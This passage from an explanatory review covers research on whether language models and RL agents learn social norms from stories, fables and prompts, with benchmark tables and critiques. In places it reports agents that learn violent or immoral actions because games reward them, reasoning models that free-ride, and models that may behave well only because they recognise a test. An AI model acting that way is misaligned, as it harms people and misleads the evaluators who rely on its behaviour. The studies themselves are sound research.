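BERT had still learned something. About 26 of every 100 plot points had the rarer label. BERT identified 14 of them and missed 12. It wrongly gave that label to 14 others and was right about the remaining 60, so it got 74 right in total. Its coefficient is therefore (14 × 60 − 14 × 12) / √(28 × 26 × 74 × 72), or about 0.34. A program that always gave the more common label would also get 74 right, but it would miss all 26 of the rarer cases, and its coefficient would be 0.

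The table shows accuracy, with the coefficient in brackets. XLNet is another language model from the same period. The first row is calculated from the study's precision and recall figures.

| | Comic | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 51% (0) | 74% (0) | 63% (0) |
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% (0.82) | 74.1% (0.34) | 65.0% (0.38) |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% (0.70) | 54.3% (0.31) | 73.1% (0.43) |
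| BERT, with extra training on the new text | – | 83.8% (0.54) | 87.4% (0.75) |
| XLNet, with extra training on the new text | – | 83.8% (0.55) | 83.9% (0.66) |

BERT was less accurate on science fiction than on *Plotto*, but both models scored slightly higher on the coefficient. What they had learned from a comic about sharing and chores applied only weakly to either text. Extra training on labelled examples from the new text helped a great deal, which suggests that the comic alone had not taught the models enough to judge other stories well. The labels may also explain some of the shortfall, because people had again judged whether the behaviour was surprising, and a villain's bad behaviour, such as opening fire on both sides, is not surprising.

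### From judging to acting

The classifier could judge behaviour described in a sentence. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used it to influence an agent's actions. A normative prior is a model that biases an agent towards acceptable actions before the agent has learned anything about its task. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar texts without extra training as 83% and 85%, but the 2019 tables show figures that high only after extra training.

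The researchers built three small worlds in which the agent reads descriptions and chooses among actions. In Playground World, it gets ready for a game and can help or annoy its teammates. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat an informant and shoot the robber, or it can do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender, which takes longer. In Clerk World, it stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps a customer or colleague, it loses the chance to earn a reward for one form.

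The simplest approach was to multiply the agent's task reward by the classifier's verdict on the action. In one version, the formula was:

reward = task reward × (score for "normative" − score for "non-normative")

In Superhero World, an agent without the prior learned the violent shortcut, while agents with the modified reward nearly always took the peaceful route. In Clerk World, agents trained with the same approach almost never helped anyone. This may be because, under the formula, an action that earns no task reward gets nothing extra, however kind it is.

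Another approach, policy shaping, uses the classifier to adjust the agent's preferences among the available actions at every step, without changing the reward. This agent helped people in the post office far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score the researchers observed. In Superhero World it favoured the peaceful route less consistently than the other agents did, and neither approach was best in every situation.

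The classifier was unreliable. On average, it was more confident that making fun of others was acceptable (0.32) than unacceptable (0.20), and more confident that walking south was unacceptable (0.37) than acceptable (0.28). Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and some workers added loaded words to neutral actions such as going somewhere or waiting. When the researchers tested each set of descriptions separately in Superhero World, the agent behaved well with two sets and showed a mix of good and bad behavior with the third. The available actions were identical each time, so the difference came from the wording.

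### Which rule did Goofus break?

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe in their own words which social principle each comic upheld or violated. They grouped the answers for 772 comics into 13 principles, such as politeness, patience and cleanliness, then trained a model on 617 of the comics and tested it on the other 155. Predicting a principle comes closer to stating a norm than calling an action good or bad does, but the model only had to choose from a list, whereas current models can put the norm of a whole story into words.

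The model's first choice was right 32.3% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three choices 52.9% of the time. Always answering "friendliness", the most common principle in the test, would have been right 17% of the time. Showing the model the picture as well as a description of it lowered its accuracy to 27.1%.

People did even worse, at 13.9% for their first choice and 36.9% for their first three. This doesn't show that the model understood the principles better, because it had learned from hundreds of examples how the researchers sorted their categories, and the people had not. The people also saw only one scene for each principle, and only 25 of them ranked each scene. None of the 25 put cleanliness first for the scene meant to illustrate it, perhaps because the scene illustrated it poorly. Many of the principles also overlap. A boy who waits while his friend finishes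 speaking is being patient, polite and attentive, but the test accepts only one of those answers.

### A conscience for adventure games

The worlds built for the normative prior were tiny. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) instead used 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, interactive stories in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking morally good or bad actions and rating the severity of each from 1 to 3. Murder was rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

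The games often reward the wrong behaviour. A player can gain points for killing a lizard gruesomely and none for helping an old man. The students labelled as immoral 17.2% of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs that experts wrote to reach the maximum score efficiently. An agent that learns from these stories by playing to win will therefore learn some bad conduct along with the good.

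Hendrycks and colleagues gave the agent an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each possible action and steers the agent away from those it rates as immoral. This model had learned from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with human moral judgments. The researchers were now using stories to test an agent's conduct rather than to teach it norms.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, tested this agent against their own, GALAD. GALAD relied on Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments from several collections, including one of real-life anecdotes. Delphi was too large to run at every step of a game, so the researchers used it in advance to train a much smaller model that suggests actions. The small model learned from transcripts of other games. The researchers weighted each example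 by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is the probability Delphi gave that the action was bad. If that probability was 90%, the example had a tenth of its normal weight. As a result, GALAD seldom considered harmful actions.

A comparable agent without a conscience had an average harm score of 2.35 and completed 3.48% of a game. The artificial conscience reduced harm to 1.48 with almost the same progress (3.39%). GALAD did better on both measures, with a harm score of 1.26 and 3.76% completed. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harm by 25% compared with the artificial conscience, but that figure is for harm per unit of progress, and the harm score itself fell by 15%. The researchers started the agents from five different points in each game, but none got far, so the scores cover only a small part of the conduct that the games allow.

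### Limits of the approach

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, norms. They suggest training it on stories from other cultures, but few traditions label their characters as clearly as *Goofus & Gallant* does. To train a classifier on Agta stories, someone would have to decide whether the winged ant was in the right. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also acknowledge Western norms in Delphi's training data, the games, and the labels.

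The classifier also labelled each sentence without access to the text before it. "He took the axe" could describe a man stealing the axe, borrowing it or taking back his own. Context seems to matter in the adventure games too. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed people 210 situations that the students had labelled in the source code, along with the 15 turns leading up to each. These people agreed with the students' label of good or bad only 67% of the time, and with the full label, including severity and who was affected, 24% of the time. They didn't always agree with one another, so context may explain only part of their disagreement with the students.

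Frazier and colleagues warn that anyone could swap the labels so that the classifier rates Goofus's behavior as good and Gallant's as bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues similarly reversed Delphi's influence on the GALAD agent. Its harm score rose from 1.26 to 2.20, and it made slightly less progress in the games (3.49% instead of 3.76%).

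## How well do current models work out the norm a story teaches?

The classifiers trained on *Goofus & Gallant* could only label sentences. Current language models can read a whole story and write out the rule it teaches, which is the second level of absorption. Judging whether that rule is right is harder, because one story can support several rules, and readers in different places may find different ones. Researchers therefore had to decide what a written norm should look like before they could score a model's answers.

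### Writing a norm down

The most common format is the rule of thumb, which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*. It joins a judgment to an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The researchers paid crowd workers to write 292,000 of these rules for 104,000 one-line situations. Most of the situations were titles of Reddit posts in which people confessed to something or asked whether they had behaved badly. Workers wrote the rules as if explaining good conduct to a five-year-old, then estimated, among other things, how many people would agree and how much pressure people feel to comply.

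One situation often involves several rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The first and last concern the person who threw the punch, and the other two concern the friend. A program that returned only the first rule would be correct but incomplete, because it would miss the theft.

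*Moral Stories* (2020) avoids this problem by starting from a single norm and having crowd workers write a story around it. Each story has a situation, a character with an intention, one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it, and a consequence for each action. The character must be able to fulfil the intention through either action, and the intention must not overlap with the norm. If the norm is about leaving tips, for example, the character should intend to pay for a meal.

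In one such story, Maria has finished dinner in a restaurant and wants to pay before her train leaves. In one version she adds a tip, and the waiter thanks her. In the other she pays the exact amount, and the waiter grumbles to the cook. A reader can find the rule by first setting aside the dinner, the train and the bill, which both versions share. That leaves the tip, and the waiter's reactions show that he expected one. The reader then generalizes the details that could have been different, so Maria becomes any customer and the waiter becomes anyone who serves her. The resulting rule is "Customers should tip the staff who serve them in restaurants."

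Someone who generalizes too little from a story gets a rule that is too specific, such as "You should tip the waiter before you catch a train", which doesn't help a customer who has no train to catch. "Be generous" is too general, because it also covers lending a neighbour a saw, and nobody could learn from it that waiters expect money. A rule at about the right level can still cover too much, as "You should pay extra to anyone who helps you" does by including doctors.

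People disagree about how general a rule should be. Forbes and colleagues gave their workers "It is rude to be selfish" as an example of a rule that applies to many situations, and a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother as an example of one that was too specific. Many readers would find the first rule nearly as empty as "Be generous."

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned these considerations into instructions for a language model. The model must write one sentence that explains the contrast between the right and wrong actions, without merely restating either action or giving a maxim such as "be good". The sentence must keep the behaviour, the people affected and any essential condition, and must not add cultural assumptions that the story doesn't support. This last instruction can make a rule too broad. Maria's story doesn't name a country, so the rule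 won't either, even though waiters expect tips in the United States but not in Japan.

### How close the rules come

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could recover the norm that the writer had started from in 1,000 stories from *Moral Stories*. The prompt included the situation, the intention and the two actions, labelled as right and wrong. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the answers from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescaled the grades to 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, averaged 0.80. It averaged 0.85 with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 0.77 when it had to reason about the story in writing first.

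This is an easy version of the task, because the labels show which action is right. In an ordinary story, a reader has to work that out from how the other characters react and how things end.

The researchers also trained the same model to infer norms, using 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For 340 of the norms, they wrote three scenes: one before the character acts, one in which the character follows the norm, and one in which the character breaks it. The correct answer is the same norm for all three, so the model can't succeed by describing what the character did. The Quixote agent had no such safeguard and copied whatever people usually did in its stories.

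The table shows the average grades. SafeWorld and CultureBank contain questions from people whose situation involves the customs of a particular place.

| Test | Instructions only | With examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moral Stories* | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| New norms from the training source | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| SafeWorld | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| CultureBank | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

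The model did much better on general norms than on local ones. The gap probably overstates the effect of culture, because the questions in SafeWorld and CultureBank, unlike those on general norms, don't pair a right action with a wrong one.

Training helped less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues gave the trained model's norms to a smaller model answering the SafeWorld questions, the share of answers that reflected the correct norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. But when two people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, they found the norm in 73% of answers based on the trained model's norms and 75% of those based on norms from the untrained model with examples, a difference well within the margin of error. Norms written by Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model without this training, raised the share to 84.3%. The models seem to have already learned many of these norms and mainly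 needed to be shown what kind of answer was wanted.

### Matching fables to morals

A harder test gives the model only the tale, without labels. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) contains 709 fables and short stories, mostly Western, with Aesop as the main source. The tales average 133 words, and each comes with a moral by its original author or translator. The model must pick this moral from five options.

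The researchers designed the four wrong options to catch different shortcuts:

- The moral of another fable with similar characters.
- The moral of another fable, with words describing this fable's characters added to it.
- A moral that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only a list of the characters' traits.
- A moral that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only the first tenth of the story.

Five graduates then tried the questions, with two reading each fable. The team replaced at least one option for 152 of the fables. Some of the replaced options were morals based on outdated values.

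In one of the fables, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who will remove it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for her reward, the wolf tells her to be grateful that she still has her head. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." One of the wrong answers, "Desperation can turn foes into allies", fits the beginning of the tale but not the end.

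This example also shows that a moral isn't always a norm. "Expect no reward for serving the wicked" is advice about how bad people behave. The wolf breaks the norm of keeping promises, but that norm isn't among the five options. *MORABLES* therefore tests whether a model can find the point of a story, which is a broader skill than finding the norm in it.

The next table shows how often several models chose the right moral. In a second version of the test, Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the right moral with "None of the other options", which became the correct answer. Random guessing would score 20% on either version. The last column shows how many of each model's wrong answers on the second version were morals it had rejected when asked about them separately.

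| Model | Right moral available | Right moral removed | Mistakes it had itself rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 17.3% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 30.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 29.3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 25.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 12.5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.6% | 18.4% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 19.0% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.4% | 6.5% | 1% |

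The best models usually recognised the right moral when they could compare it with the other options. When the right moral was not among the options, the top three models chose a wrong one in roughly 70% to 83% of cases. Some of these mistakes seem to reflect a bias against answering "none", since the model had already rejected the moral it chose. But in most of GPT-4o's mistakes, it chose a moral it had already accepted.

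In the separate questions, GPT-4o had to say whether a given moral was the fable's, true or false. It was right 81.3% of the time, but a program that always answered "false" would have scored 80%, because four out of five morals were wrong. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the right morals, and these figures imply that it also accepted about 21% of the wrong ones. It could tell right morals from wrong ones, but its standard for accepting a moral was too loose. People might also be more lenient when they consider one moral at a time, since a fable can have more than one point.

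When the models chose a wrong moral, it was most often one based on the story's opening. GPT-4o made this mistake in 8.1% of its answers, which accounted for about half of its errors. This is a serious weakness for learning norms, because in many tales, such as those about tricksters, it is the ending that shows the conduct was wrong.

### Recognising the tale or understanding it?

These fables are widely available online, often with their morals, so a model could remember the answers. Marcuzzo and colleagues tried to detect this by altering the tales. Swapping the animals for similar ones reduced GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.2%, so the model wasn't just associating particular animals with particular morals, though it may still have recognised the plot.

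Adding empty sentences lowered accuracy more. The researchers put a remark such as "It is what it is" before or after the story, and included a matching moral, such as "Accept things as they are", among the options. One such sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points, and one at each end lowered it by eight. With every alteration combined, it fell to 71.7%. Marcuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on superficial patterns. That may be true, but printed fables often state the moral in the last line, so it would be sensible for a reader to give extra weight to a closing remark.

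The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, both scored below the best ordinary ones, and Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that scale matters more than reasoning at length. Their figures don't fully support this. R1 beat DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without the extra reasoning, by more than six points, and o3-mini probably did badly because it is small.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and today's models are much more capable, so the scores almost certainly understate what models can do now. Newer scores will be hard to interpret, though, because later models have had more chances to memorise the fables. Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest writing stories that no model has seen.

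*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also uses the fables, to check whether training a model on moral dilemmas from literature improves its judgment elsewhere. A model is consistent if its verdict stays the same when the options are reordered. It could do this by making the same mistake every time, so the paper separately tests whether the verdict is right by comparing it with the fable's accepted moral.

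### Films from four countries

In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer and refuses to feed the idle grasshopper in winter. Many readers would say the moral is to work hard, but others might say that those who have plenty should share. A test with one correct answer would mark one group wrong. The counts of words for justice and loyalty in German, Italian and Portuguese collections suggested that traditional tales emphasise different values, and readers' backgrounds add further variation.

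In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) compared the norms that GPT-4o and people found in film plots. They used English Wikipedia plot summaries for 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people with a background in the film's country read each summary and wrote three to five rules of thumb. GPT-4o wrote five rules for each plot from a prompt that didn't mention culture, and another five after being told to answer as someone with that country's background. People from the country who hadn't written any rules then rated them.

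GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones. They averaged at least 3.8 out of 5 in every country and were significantly less accurate than the human rules only for China, by 0.2 points. Raters found the human rules more specific to the culture, though neither set was very specific, with averages between 1.7 and 2.8 out of 5. Telling the model which background to adopt made no significant difference. General rules tend to get high accuracy ratings because people almost everywhere will agree with them.

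The raters also thought that GPT-4o's rules were less stereotyped than the human ones. This could be because the model's developers trained it to avoid stereotypes, or because it wrote so little that was specific to any country. To find out, Liu and colleagues asked it to rate rules as if it were a person from each of the four countries. Answering as a Chinese person, it was most likely to disagree with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time". Chinese raters moderately agreed with it, which is not surprising after years of complaints about 72-hour working weeks. The model therefore left out what was distinctive about a culture when it wrote rules, but exaggerated it when it imitated people.

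When the model rated rules without being told a country, its ratings were closest to those it gave as an American. The average distance was 0.12 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. These figures compare the model's default ratings with those it gave as someone from each country, not with ratings from real people. The human sample is also limited, because most participants came from a recruitment service whose workers live in English-speaking countries. People who had never left China or Iran might have found norms that differed even more.

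### One story, fourteen languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people in 14 countries with different main languages, and several language models, to write morals for the same stories. They took a Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each country and machine-translated it into all 14 languages, producing 196 texts. Three people in the matching country wrote a moral for each text, 588 people in all. The models were instructed to answer as a native speaker from that country.

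A program then measured how similar the morals were in meaning. On average, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to the human morals than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. The models' morals seem to fall in the middle of the range of human opinion. Across more than 2,100 comparisons, readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition tested.

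However, the models gave much the same moral whichever country it was meant to come from. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper describe this as a loss of cultural variety, but their human results suggest that the loss is mostly of individual variety. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant. Three readers in Korea therefore disagreed with one another nearly as much as they disagreed with readers in Italy. Each model wrote only one moral per text, so the comparison can't show whether its morals would have varied more within one language.

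The two sets of morals also expressed different values. The researchers had GPT-4o check each moral for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. Human readers wrote morals like "Fate always finds you", which doesn't tell anyone how to behave, while the models nearly always wrote something more like a rule. The models favoured security and benevolence, which people also mentioned often, and neglected power, achievement and pleasure, which people mentioned less. When Gemini did the labelling, it found values in many more of the morals, but the differences between people and models followed the same order.

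The human sample may exaggerate the contrast slightly, because Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals for resembling a model's answer. They wanted to exclude people who had used a chatbot, but some of the discarded morals may have been obvious ones that people thought of themselves. The main results held when Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back.

### The same lesson in a different story

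In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by asking models to write a story for a given lesson. They used 414 English and Arabic proverbs, with translations covering 15 languages in total. Four small open models wrote about 13,000 stories, half from the original proverb and half from a translation. If a model connected a lesson with its culture, one would expect stories written from a translation to keep something of the original setting.

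A program that compares meanings rated the paired stories as similar overall, but their plots often differed. The original proverb "More haste, less speed" led to a story about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails, while a translation led to one about a café worker who succeeds by staying calm. The original Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" led to a story about a desert journey by a man called Ahmed and his companions, and a translation led to one about a romance writer who ignores distractions.

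The café story keeps the lesson but turns a warning into a success. That could affect how well it teaches people or models, because in the Canadian and Chinese honesty experiments, only stories about a praised hero had a detectable effect.

Alshaalan and colleagues report that 96% of 500 closely matched pairs gave the active roles to different characters or things, and that 69% shifted power between them. The researchers had selected pairs that showed such changes, so these percentages don't describe the stories as a whole. Across all the stories, characters who act had about as much power in both versions, while those acted upon had somewhat less in the versions from translated proverbs.

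It is also doubtful that the models always kept the lesson. One pair of stories comes from the proverb "Ignorance is bliss". In the first, an entrepreneur discovers hidden risks in an AI system, and in the second, an artist learns new techniques and develops their own style. The second seems closer to praising knowledge. A program that compares the overall meaning of two texts can easily miss such a reversal, so a person would need to read the stories to confirm that the models had kept the norm.

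Stories by different models were also alike, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88, where 1 means identical. A user who switched to another of these models would probably not have found a different cultural perspective.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The third level of absorption is judging new cases. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested a version of this without stories in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 ordinary actions, such as laughing or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each action in each situation.

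The models made the societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the actual ratings. The ratio averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimated differences were, on average, less than half the measured ones. The models were also poor at estimating which societies were stricter about what. The correlation between the estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

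The second problem seems to be the more basic one. A forecaster with little information should keep their guesses close together. To minimize squared error, the guesses should vary only r times as much as the truth, where r is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of about 0.27, the models' estimates should have varied roughly a quarter as much as the ratings did, but they varied nearly half as much. Spreading the estimates further apart would therefore have made them less accurate. To improve them, the models would need more information about which societies differ, or the researchers would need a better way to get that information out of them.

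All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. An assistant that relied on these estimates would be a little too strict on average.

The models were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. They generally did better on behaviours that disapproving people would call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about these differences. A travel writer will mention a country where couples don't kiss in public, but probably not one where people mind slightly more if you talk in a library. Stories may well have the same bias, since a shocking breach makes a better plot than a mildly irritating one. The pattern comes from only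 15 behaviours, so it may not apply to norms in general.

In a test with 16 societies, asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But the language of the question can't explain every difference between societies. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

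The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of the participants in a typical society were students. To check whether this explained the weak correlations, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. In three cases out of four, these ratings were closest to the ones the models gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. A model given the story about Maria and her train would therefore probably respond as if she were in America and owed the waiter a tip.

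## Does a story in the prompt change how a model acts?

The fourth level of absorption requires a model to act on a norm, not just make a judgement, as it does when it estimates how people in Algeria feel about someone laughing in a library. The easiest way to test whether a story can lead a model to act on a norm is to put the story in a trained model's prompt, give the model a choice, and see what it does.

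Putting a story in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model as before. Training on the story, however, can affect conversations that never mention it. The children in the honesty experiments also heard a story just before they had to act, but a child may still remember the George Washington story a week later.

A prompt experiment can therefore show whether a story changes how a model acts, and it can reveal norms the model had already learned in training. It can't show that the story has taught the model a lasting norm.

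### A game that rewards free riders

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each of N players receives T tokens and puts some number t of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplier m, and the players share it equally, whatever they put in. A player's payoff for the round is:

π = T − t + m(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, gave four players 10 tokens each, multiplied whatever they put in the pot by 1.5 and split the result equally. If everyone gives everything, the pot of 40 grows to 60 and each player ends with 15. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 10. If three players give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 30 grows to 45, so the three givers end with 11.25 each and the free rider, who also has the 10 tokens they kept, ends with 21.25.

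A player gets back only 0.375 (1.5/4) of each token they give, so within a single round they always do better by keeping it, even though everyone would gain if everyone gave. Unlike the Agta in their sharing game, players can't direct their gifts to a friend. But they play five rounds and learn the total after each one, so they can respond to what the group does.

### Twelve prompts and one model

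Großmann and colleagues tested the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that shared stories enable people to cooperate on a large scale. They had copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, play a game. Each copy received the rules and one of twelve prompts. Eight prompts contained a summary of a story about cooperation. Of the four controls, one had no story, one instructed the agent to maximise its own reward, and two contained nonsense stories. The researchers introduced every story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", and added that the agent's mother had read it every night.

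They ran 100 games per prompt with four agents who all had the same prompt. In another version, one of the four always gave nothing. They also ran 400 games in which each agent received a prompt at random. The table gives the average results.

| Prompt | Tokens given, all with the same prompt | Tokens given by the other three when one never gives | Earnings over five rounds in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
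| Old man and his sons (family unity) | 96% | 61% | 63.6 |
| Turnip (every contribution matters) | 95% | 66% | 65.2 |
| Teamwork (combining strengths) | 91% | 55% | 67.1 |
| Spoons (helping each other by sharing) | 91% | 72% | 64.4 |
| Musketeers (alliance) | 85% | 58% | 65.5 |
| Peacemaker (an Iroquois legend about consensus) | 84% | 58% | 66.3 |
| Soup (pooling food) | 77% | 60% | 68.2 |
| Nonsense story about a plumber | 72% | 60% | 68.4 |
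| Odyssey (wisdom and alliances) | 71% | 55% | 68.2 |
| Nonsense story about a carrot | 66% | 60% | 70.7 |
| No story | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Told to maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |

When all four agents shared a cooperation story, they gave 86% of their tokens on average, compared with 55% without a story. But agents with a nonsense story gave 69%, so nearly half of the increase occurred even when the story had nothing to do with cooperation. The *Odyssey* did no better than a nonsense story about a plumber. Perhaps the prompt's mention of a mother reading at bedtime suggested a well-brought-up character.

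The ranking stayed much the same in groups of 16 and 32, and agents gave about as much as before, with or without a story. This is odd, because in a group of 32 each token given returns less than 0.05 to the giver, so a player weighing the payoffs would have more reason to hold back.

The agents did respond to a free rider. With one in the group, agents given a cooperation story gave 61% on average, about the same as agents given a nonsense story (60%). This fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, since people stop queueing when others push in. But a selfish player who gives only to keep others giving would also stop giving.

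In mixed groups the ranking reversed, and the agents told to maximise their own reward earned the most. This is weaker evidence about stories than it seems, because all members of a group receive the same share of the pot, so whoever gives less always earns more than the others. Großmann and colleagues also write that collaboration declined in mixed groups, but their payoffs suggest that it barely changed. Every token given adds half a token to the group's total, so an agent's average earnings over five rounds are 50 plus half of what the average agent gave. The twelve figures in the last column average 69.4, which means that agents gave about 38.7 of their 50 tokens, or 77%, compared with an average of 78% in the first column. The stories apparently made agents about as generous as before, and the selfish agents earned more because of it.

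### What else could explain the effect?

Großmann and colleagues raise several doubts about their own work. Anyone who wants an agent to cooperate could simply tell it to. The stories are full of words about teamwork, and those words might have the same effect in any order. The researchers also didn't match the stories for emotion or complexity, and they used only one model.

In a later, extended version of the paper, Großmann and colleagues report preliminary results in which the stories' vocabulary, without the narrative, still increased cooperation, but less than the full stories did. They also scored the emotional tone of each story from −1 to 1. The tale of the old man and his sons had the lowest score (−0.04) and produced the most giving, while the Peacemaker legend had the highest (0.40) and ranked sixth of the eight for giving, so a cheerful tone probably doesn't explain why some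 stories led to more giving than others. On a conference poster, they report the same pattern with Llama 3.3 70B, but that model is closely related to the first, and they list replication across models as future work.

A more serious problem is that the sentence introducing the stories told the agent that the story influences its behaviour, so an agent that gave more may just have been doing as it was told. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language models, shows how much such a sentence can affect results. In an earlier study of fake news, the researchers instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

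The audit also tested whether six recent models could identify what each experiment was about from the simulation's instructions. They answered correctly in 65% of cases overall, and in about 91% of those involving public goods and shared resources. A model that can identify the game was probably also trained on text that presents cooperation as the admirable way to play it. It might then behave well because it recognises the test, which wouldn't tell us how it would treat a colleague's computer.

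Putting the game in a story without a moral doesn't seem to change giving much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote the rules of a public goods game as a community project in which members make investments. Average giving went from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens out of 20, but this was a single run, and agents who already give 94% can't give much more. The paper also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tend to free-ride. Großmann's results come from an older type of model and may not hold for reasoning models.

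### Cooperation without a norm

Even if the stories did make agents cooperate, cooperation alone wouldn't show that they followed a social norm. Agents who all give 9 tokens may be copying each other, or hoping for something in return. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these explanations by asking agents about their expectations, which Großmann and colleagues didn't do. Their experiment used no stories. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a similar game. After each round, every agent privately reported how much it thought people typically give (an empirical expectation) and how much it thought was acceptable to give. The second question only approximates Bicchieri's normative expectation, which concerns what others expect of you.

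Agents adjusted their giving towards both the amount they considered acceptable and the amount they considered typical. On average, an agent that gave one token less than it considered acceptable increased its next contribution by about 0.21 tokens, separately from the effect of what it considered typical. This is some evidence that ideas about what one ought to do affected the agents' behaviour. The effect varied a lot between models, from 0.66 tokens for Mistral 7B to almost none for GPT-4o-mini, which often declined to name an acceptable amount.

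Asking the questions also affected how much agents gave. Including each agent's answers in its later prompts was enough to raise contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens in all four models, so asking about a norm can change the behavior being measured. The same method would still improve the bedtime story experiment. If a story about a turnip raised both what agents gave and what they thought others expected, the effect would look much more like a norm.

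### Negative stories and moral judgement

Stories can also make a model's judgement worse. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about right and wrong, with and without negative stories in the prompt. It reports average drops in accuracy of 12% to 31% with the stories. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, went from 60% to 49% correct. Accuracy fell most on morally ambiguous situations and questions about vulnerable people, and less on questions about clear physical harm or outright dishonesty.

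Some models grew more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, but others started to condemn harmless behaviour, which also counts as an error, so we can't simply conclude that the stories made the models less moral. Yu and colleagues compared the stories only with an empty prompt, so we can't tell how much of the increase in errors came from the stories' content. A long passage about gardening might also distract a model, just as the nonsense story about a plumber made agents more generous.

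### Does a good deed lead to another?

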